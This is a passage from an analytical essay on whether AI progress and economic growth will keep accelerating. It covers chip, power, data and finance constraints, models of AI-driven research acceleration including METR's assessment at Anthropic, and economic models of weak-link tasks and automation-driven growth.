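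Prices support the view that chips are scarce. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting computing power used to fall by about 30 percent a year, but rose by about 30 percent in four months in early 2026. The rise may reflect strong demand as well as weak supply, since demand for AI coding tools had just jumped. Either way, companies wanted more chips than they could get at the old price.

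AI companies have responded partly by shifting the use of existing chips to whoever will pay most. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Deals like this let one company keep growing at its old pace without adding to the world's supply of chips. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, though these chips need scarce memory too.

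### Electricity and grid connections

The world produces enough electricity for AI. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, under 2 percent of the total. But getting a large amount of it to one place takes years. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) names gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks, on a timeline of up to six years.

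Developers in the United States have tried to avoid waiting for a grid connection by planning gas-fired power plants on site. Their projects total 47 gigawatts, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of them have started clearing land or building. A plant that is isolated from the grid also needs backup for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so the IEA calculates that it needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Turbines are also scarce because orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. The IEA expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, which would be a substantial addition but much less than developers have planned.

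The IEA's central forecast has the electricity use of AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030. That is about 25 percent a year, half the growth rate of 2025, so the agency expects growth to slow. The IEA's solar projections repeatedly levelled off too early, but this time it names the equipment that would limit growth, and it thinks demand could exceed its forecast after 2030 as manufacturers expand. Computing power would also slow less than electricity use, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year.

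### Training data

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, and the supply of such text grows slowly. A common rule for training is to increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. The amount of text then grows with the square root of computing power, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, even a reserve ten times the text already in use would last less than three years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

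Developers have found a partial way around the shortage of text. A system can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming exercises and mathematical proofs, and learn from its own successful attempts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, says AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it could get thousands of rounds of checked practice. Training this way requires more computing power and practice problems instead of more text. It helps much less where nobody can easily check an answer, as with legal strategy or project management. Scarce data could therefore slow progress in those fields without slowing it on METR's automatically scored tasks.

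### Finance

Money became a new kind of constraint in 2026. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of the year. That was more than the $542.9 billion of cash their businesses generated, the first such shortfall in records going back to 2011.

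They filled the gap by cutting share buybacks by 83 percent, drawing on reserves, borrowing and selling shares. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Meta is paying only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects, and will lease the buildings once they are finished. Investors have started to worry. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

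Without outside finance, growth would slow a great deal but not stop. The five companies' own cash grew by 29 percent in a year, and the computing capacity a dollar buys grows by 49 percent a year. If spending kept pace with their cash, it would therefore buy about 1.9 times as much new capacity each year as the year before. Even flat spending would add to the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million H100s, after a tripling that year. If buyers had kept spending at the 2025 level, the stock would have doubled in 2026 and grown by about 74 percent in 2027, ignoring chips that wear out. This is why Epoch AI expects no "wall" when spending levels off.

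Optimists reply that investment will continue as long as revenue follows. Todd describes a "flywheel" in which customers pay for AI and companies spend the money on more computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon and 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure, but the four largest spenders raised capital spending by 84 percent. Customers are paying for some of this expansion, but investors still supply part of the money. Amazon told investors "We can fund this plan" and said its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. The extrapolated spending for 2030 alone, $7.1 trillion, would be about seven times that revenue.

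Epoch AI puts the limit in a similar place. Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require spending on AI to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. At that point, the premise that computing power will keep growing depends on the premise that AI will raise economic output. A forecaster therefore can't assume that computing power will keep growing at this rate into the 2030s and infer from it that AI will transform the economy.

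### Getting more from the same compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computing power. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Multiplying this by fivefold growth in physical compute gives 14-fold growth in "effective" compute a year.

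Suppose, as a simplification, that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, and that the horizon now doubles every four months. If growth in physical compute slowed from 5× to 2.5× a year while algorithms kept improving, effective compute would still grow sevenfold a year, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen to about five and a half months. If algorithms contributed nothing, the doubling time would be seven months. Four doublings would therefore take six months to a year longer than forecast.

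Efficiency gains have made any given AI task much cheaper, and the IEA says the energy used per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people keep moving to more demanding uses. When an AI system reasons at length or works through many steps on its own, it can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as it would for a simple text reply. At a tenfold saving each year, it takes three years to offset a thousandfold increase. The newest systems are therefore expensive even as older capabilities become almost free. Todd reports that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as before, and Meta told investors that its Muse model takes a lot of computing power to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Evaluation is expensive for the same reason, since testing the newest systems now means running long tasks, often several times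 each.

If money or chips run short, existing AI capabilities should keep getting cheaper and spreading, but the first system to complete a month-long task may arrive later than forecast or cost too much for most users.

A chip shortage could slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in computing power, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same scarce chips. Still, METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration in late 2025, so something else must have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI systems took over AI research, they could improve algorithms fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding each further improvement.

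## Whether AI that does AI research makes growth faster than exponential

Forethought's argument points to the strongest reason to think that extrapolating today's curves underestimates AI. People did almost all the research behind the early years of those curves, and hiring limits how quickly a company can add researchers. But a company can copy an AI system that does research, and each improvement to the system increases the research effort that goes into the next one. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong enough, growth becomes hyperbolic, like the population in the doomsday equation.

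### How strong the loop has to be

A simple model sets two forces against each other. Let A be AI quality, measured by how much research a system does in a given time, and let R be the total research input. With suitable units, the percentage growth rate of A is

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research helps. At λ = 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. In practice λ is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of AI quality makes the next percentage gain twice as hard.

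Once AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A. Setting R equal to A gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). The table shows one case of each kind, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| β | Growth | First four doubling times, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | speeds up | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
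| 1 | stays exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | slows down | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |

In the first case, the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. All three cases start at the same speed, so the current speed of AI progress doesn't show which one applies.

It is also not enough to show that ideas are getting harder to find, because that is true in all three rows. While people do the research, steady growth requires R^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. Under Moore's law, chip density grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, so λ/β is about 5. In this model, if chips had done the research on chips, with research effort proportional to their density, progress would have accelerated even though each doubling took more research than the one before.

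A chip that is twice as dense doesn't do twice as much research, and the model has the same weakness when applied to AI. Nobody has established how much more research a company gets from a system with twice the time horizon or five more ECI points, so λ and β can't be estimated from the public curves.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and better AI doesn't automatically mean more chips. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the labour but not the compute, growth speeds up only when λ is more than twice β.

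### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that benchmark progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

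METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its latest view.

Outsiders can check little of this and have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued, plausibly, that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show competitors how to go faster.

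The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to a normal pace. METR also says it may have underestimated the change, partly because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months.

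Its findings came after Anthropic's statement in September that no sustained doubling of progress had occurred. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The later estimate includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger concedes that, with the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

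The unreleased models make a single jump harder to defend, but a jump combined with a steeper slope is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well. Distinguishing a jump from a steeper slope matters for forecasts because a jump from one unusually good model may not happen again, whereas a steeper slope adds to progress every month.

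Even if the full 1.9 is right, it doesn't show faster-than-exponential growth. AECI is built like the ECI, so a straight line in it corresponds to an exponentially growing time horizon, and a steeper straight line only to a shorter doubling time. For hyperbolic growth, the slope has to keep rising. Either the beginning of a runaway loop or a single lasting improvement in research methods would look like one change of slope in one year.

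### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in years. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she works backwards from the doubled pace to what AI must be doing for Anthropic's researchers:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms. Since training compute didn't speed up, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for doubt about AI's share of the acceleration, she uses 2 to 3.
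2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiment compute. If both matter equally and only labour has sped up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. After several months of it, she puts the present gain at about 10 times.

She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten would not be equivalent, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

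Cotra then supposes that the acceleration compounds: faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Under that assumption, her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In the model's terms, she assumes that λ is high enough relative to β to outweigh the fixed supply of experiment compute. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which gives this assumption some support, though the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

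Her estimate of the labour gain is very sensitive to the starting figure. If algorithms provided half of the earlier progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, her first two steps give these results:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Gain in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 1.8 | 3 |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 4.6 | 21 |

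The share of progress that comes from algorithms matters too. Epoch AI's general estimates are that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, which makes that share about 39 percent. Doubling the pace of progress would then require algorithms to improve 3.6 times as fast and labour to rise 13-fold.

Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. In one of its own experiments in 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

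### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note that he presents as his own opinion, Thomas Kwa of METR asked how much more research this represents.

He supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. In the standard Cobb-Douglas model, which multiplies the inputs together with each raised to the power of its share, research output rises by

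8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Eight times as much code leads to less than three times as much research, because faster coding doesn't speed up deciding what to try, interpreting results or talking to other researchers.

The Cobb-Douglas model assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa varied this elasticity and found that his answer hardly changed.

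| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

In the top row, additional code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers code for much less of the week and spend the time they save on everything else. They can produce eight times the code only if AI makes each hour of coding 23 times as productive. In the bottom row, they spend most of the week coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase.

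The figure also rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even instant coding would free only the half of the week spent on coding, so code output could at most double.

Kwa lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times to account for the possibility that AI speeds up routine code more than important code. If AI-written code is also nearly twice as long for the same result, the estimate falls to about 2 times. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a diagram of a project's dependencies that nobody would have drawn by hand. Kwa calls such extras "Cadillac tasks", a term he takes from Tom Cunningham.

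Compute is a second bottleneck. Kwa cites the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that research progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with compute to the power of 0.45. A 2.8-fold gain in labour alone would then make research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require a gain of about 3.5-fold. These figures leave out growth in training compute. Under Cotra's assumptions, with algorithms providing half of all progress, a 2.8-fold labour gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.3 times.

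Kwa's forward calculation and Cotra's backward one therefore differ by a factor of more than three. Part of the gap may reflect real change, because Anthropic has trained better models since the second quarter, when Kwa's data end. AI may also help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out to keep his estimate cautious. Finally, METR's 1.9 may be too high, or AI may account for less of it than METR thinks. Published data aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

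The same bottleneck would apply if AI replaced human researchers altogether. Dwarkesh Patel, as quoted by Noahpinion, expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it works ten times as fast and never stops. If experiment compute stays fixed and matters as much as labour, the square-root rule implies that 50 times the labour would still improve algorithms about 7 times as fast at first. But that rule is a guess even for today's modest gains, and the speedup could be much smaller if experiments limit progress more as labour becomes plentiful.

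### The case for a weak loop

Technology writer Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is far too weak to cause runaway growth. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and he expects AI to become far better than people in fields where computers can check the answers, such as mathematics.

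The model can turn his estimate into a prediction. Suppose AI multiplies what Anthropic's staff and computers achieve, and that these other inputs keep growing at a rate n. If AI quality grows at a rate g, research input grows at n + g. Growth is steady when λ(n + g) = βg, which gives

g = λn / (β − λ)

Without AI's help, the growth rate would be λn/β, so the loop multiplies it by 1/(1 − λ/β). A loop at half the critical strength (λ/β = 0.5) doubles the growth rate, but growth is still exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential only when λ/β reaches 1, where the formula breaks down.

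If Naam's "sustain itself" means λ/β = 1, he puts the current ratio between 0.1 and 0.2, which means AI would speed up progress by 11 to 25 percent in the long run. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a similar speed-up for 2026, of 15 to 30 percent.

METR's central estimate implies a stronger loop. Attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.4. That is two to four times Naam's figure but less than half the ratio required for runaway growth. This conversion assumes that one year's pace will continue. If that pace came from a burst of easy improvements, the loop would be weaker than the ratio suggests. The loop could also strengthen as AI takes over more of the work, and so still cross the threshold.

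Naam wrote before METR's assessment, which directly challenges his claim that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating but bears much less on some of his other arguments. He relied on public data, and at Anthropic the acceleration shows up most clearly in unreleased models. But METR studied only one company, so he could still be right about the industry as a whole.

His evidence on autonomy is largely unaffected. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and any failure stopped the work, a model would finish about 22 percent of projects unaided. Anthropic's chart showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of research tasks but completing none autonomously. According to CNA, METR also later judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions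 on its own to the most important stages of training.

But Naam infers too much from this. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR thinks this was enough to bring progress close to double its old pace. METR (2026) had already criticised the company, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Low autonomy is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI with human supervision can shorten the doubling time.

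Garicano and Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they are sceptical because each gain takes more research than the last. Noahpinion reports that they also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes a runaway less likely, because a runaway needs a higher λ when β is higher, but the figures for Moore's law show that one is still possible. The sceptics need evidence that difficulty rises faster than AI's contribution to research, and the growing effort behind each gain isn't enough to show this.

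METR's assessment addresses only part of this argument. Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from adding training compute faster, but AI assistants also cost money to run, and their use has grown. METR saw Anthropic's figures for spending on AI agents, but the public report doesn't show how much that spending rose for each AECI point gained. If Anthropic doubled its pace by spending many times more on agents, Garicano and Imas's pattern has continued in a different part of the budget.

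## Why a huge gain in one task can add little to total output

Faster AI research would produce better AI systems sooner, but those systems would not necessarily make the economy grow much faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the disagreement in experts' forecasts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

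The output premise, that a gain measured on one kind of task raises total output by a similar amount, did not hold in computing or drug research.

### Transistors and new drugs

Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, which is between 26 and 27 doublings. Over the same period, American income per person grew at its usual 2 percent a year and doubled about one and a half times. In a Stanford business school podcast, which McDowell (2026) wrote up, Jones guessed that the extra computing power had made him perhaps twice as productive. A computer inverts a matrix for him almost instantly, but he still has to decide which matrix to invert and which theory to test.

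Computers may have contributed a lot even though the growth rate stayed steady. Jones suggests that improvements get harder to find within each technology, so growth would have slowed if the combustion engine, and later the computer, had not followed electricity. He calls this a hypothesis, and nobody can check it by observing an American economy that never had computers. If he is right, AI could matter as much as electricity did and still leave growth at 2 percent.

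The mismatch is even larger in drug research. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and roughly $500 in 2022. But in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They suggested several causes, including stricter regulators and the growing stock of good medicines that a new one has to beat. Cheap sequencing doesn't help much with either, and it doesn't shorten the years of trials on patients.

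The decline in drug approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. Scannell and three co-authors reported in 2020 that approvals per dollar had since risen somewhat, and they gave part of the credit to better genetic evidence about the causes of disease. So sequencing may have begun to raise approvals per dollar, but by a far smaller factor than its own cost has fallen.

### The weak-link formula

Deciding what to test and running clinical trials are weak links, meaning necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit the output of the whole process. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer, whose "O-ring" model is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. That failure would have destroyed the shuttle even if every other part had been perfect.

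To put a number on this, divide the economy's work into two groups of tasks. AI multiplies the output of one group by x, while the other group stays as it is. If the improving group starts with a share s of total costs, a standard production function gives total output, as a multiple of its starting level, as

Y = [s · x^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. At σ = 0, an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, every task is essential. The exponent on x is then negative, so the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero as x grows without limit, which leaves

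Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this result to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to half of all paid labour, which is about a third of GDP. The table adds larger shares and a higher σ.

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.20× |
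| 33% | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× | 38× |
| 50% | 1.35× | 2× | 8× | 512× |
| 95% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× | 512 billion× |

Two economists could agree that AI will soon do half of all work in unlimited amounts, yet disagree about whether the economy will double or grow 512-fold because they assume different values of σ. At σ = 1, every entry in the table would be infinite. Much of the dispute about the output premise comes from disagreement over σ and the share of work that AI takes over.

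Even a very good AI would not produce the enormous numbers on the right. At σ = 0.9, a tenfold improvement in half of the economy multiplies total output by 2.9, and a thousandfold improvement multiplies it by 17. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold improvement multiplies output by 1.8, and no improvement in that half could multiply it by more than 2. If tasks are poor substitutes, most of the economic gain comes from the first few doublings of a capability, and later doublings add almost nothing.

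The table's figures also hold only if nobody changes jobs. If everyone whose work AI takes over moves to the remaining tasks, and does them as well as the people already there, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). For a third of the economy at σ = 0.3, the total gain is then 78 percent instead of 19 percent. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the truth at first, but it is easily mistaken for the long-run effect.

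### Evidence on how well tasks substitute for each other

Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how well tasks substitute for each other, at 0.3. There is no standard statistic for this, so they start from estimates of how well capital substitutes for labour. They cite a review of many studies in which the average estimate is 0.3, and two more recent papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as upper limits for σ because firms also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

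The gain in output varies widely even within this range. If a third of the economy's work could be done in unlimited amounts and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and 158 percent at σ = 0.7.

Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously over that time, but its price fell even faster. This fits an elasticity below 1, since the share should have grown if the elasticity were above 1. The early rise is also consistent with an elasticity below 1 if firms were then finding new uses for computers faster than prices fell. Computing is the closest precedent for AI, but it is only one technology.

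### Why the growth fades

Suppose AI handles tasks that make up half of the economy's costs and its output on them doubles every year. The other half doesn't improve, and σ is 0.5.

| Year | Output of the AI tasks | Total output | Growth over the previous year | AI tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
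| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The second column grows exponentially at a constant rate, yet the economy grows fastest in the first year and has almost stopped growing by the tenth. A forecaster who watched only the AI tasks would see no reason for the slowdown. As the output of these tasks becomes abundant, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so each further doubling applies to a smaller part of the economy.

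In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how rapid productivity growth in some industries raises costs in others, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A nurse cares for about as many patients as before, but hospitals have to offer wages that compete with those in industries where output per worker has risen sharply. Care therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods and takes up a larger share of total spending. Jones (2025) concludes from this that growth depends much less on what an economy already does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

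Workers at a weak link can benefit from this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. He expects wages to fall in jobs that AI can do entirely, such as driving for Uber.

Even a large gain of this kind may be a one-off. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Once everyone had electric light, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster because of it. They contrast the light bulb with technologies that affect growth for longer, and consider the future effect of generative AI uncertain. For growth to stay high, AI would have to keep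 spreading to new tasks or speed up the discovery of new ideas.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which both of these things happen. They began with American data since 1950. In the model, firms can use people or machines for each task, and they switch to machines when machines become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes in later years, because machines keep improving faster than people. In simplified form,

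productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. For American private business since 1950, the baseline is −0.1 percent a year, capital's share averages 0.35, and machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying the last two figures and adding the baseline gives TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that 87 percent of this growth would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even with machines still improving at the old ones. By this account, growth came mostly from automating more tasks, and better machines for the same few tasks would have added little.

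These results depend on what they call "one key assumption and one heroic measurement". The key assumption is that the tasks firms automate next have higher labour costs, on average, than tasks overall. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The most speculative measurement is the share of tasks that machines perform. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much firms had automated each one over the decades. From its answers, they calculated that automation in private business rose from 33 percent of tasks in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation went half as fast as those estimates, the calculated lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical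 result therefore depends heavily on a chatbot's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti plan to refine and repeat.

To project the future, they add a feedback loop in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two sets of numbers. One continues the pattern of private business as a whole, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry.

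| March 2026 version | Past pattern continues | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Infinite income | not this century | around 2060 |

In the slow scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the fast one, growth becomes hyperbolic, as in the doomsday equation, but the explosion still takes more than 30 years because people remain necessary for some tasks until near the end. The fast scenario also starts with growth at about twice the usual US rate, so even its first year doesn't match the actual US economy.

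Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and its figures have already changed. In the revised simulation that Jones presented in May, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent. This happens in 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

The number Φ (phi) plays the same role as the ratio λ/β did for AI research, and growth explodes when it is above 1. Below 1, the long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ = 0.95 and n = 1 percent, the rate is 19 percent a year. So even the slow scenario eventually leads to growth close to the 20 to 30 percent that Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires, but the economy takes far more than a lifetime to get there. The long-run rate is also very sensitive to small errors in Φ. It would be 9 percent with a Φ of 0.90 and 32 percent with 0.97, and the data aren't good enough to distinguish between these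 values.

The near-term result depends less on assumptions about the distant future. Jones and Tonetti tried three: people always remain necessary for 3 percent of tasks, their share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. In the slow scenario, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, then diverge completely. If some tasks always need people, growth ends up at the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

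### Can AI remove the remaining links?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) sees little in the model that is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output would be 4 percent higher by 2040, but his objections also apply to the later version.

In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks. Baumol's logic supports him, because when everything else has become cheap, most spending goes to the tasks that are still slow, and anyone who speeds one up can make a lot of money.

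Firms can also redesign a process so that it no longer needs the slow task. Shops once relied on staff to mark prices and count stock by hand. With barcodes and scanners, a till looks up the price and updates the inventory at each sale, so shops did not need a machine to write price tags. Redesign takes time, which suggests that tasks substitute for each other better over decades than over a year or two. A σ estimated from past data may therefore be too low for a long forecast, especially if AI helps with the redesign.

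Coey also points out that the model treats all ideas as one kind, so it can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI, the loop METR studied at Anthropic. He doubts that the numbers linking research to ideas will stay the same once AI helps scientists search the literature and choose experiments. He suggests adding "digital workers", whose number would grow with investment instead of with the human population. He concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

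Digital workers are central to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If a firm doubles its machines but not its staff, output less than doubles because there are too few people to run them. AI that can replace the staff removes this limit, so investment can double both machines and workers, and output doubles too. Some of the extra output pays for more machines and AI workers, while better ideas make each more productive. Together, these effects make growth accelerate.

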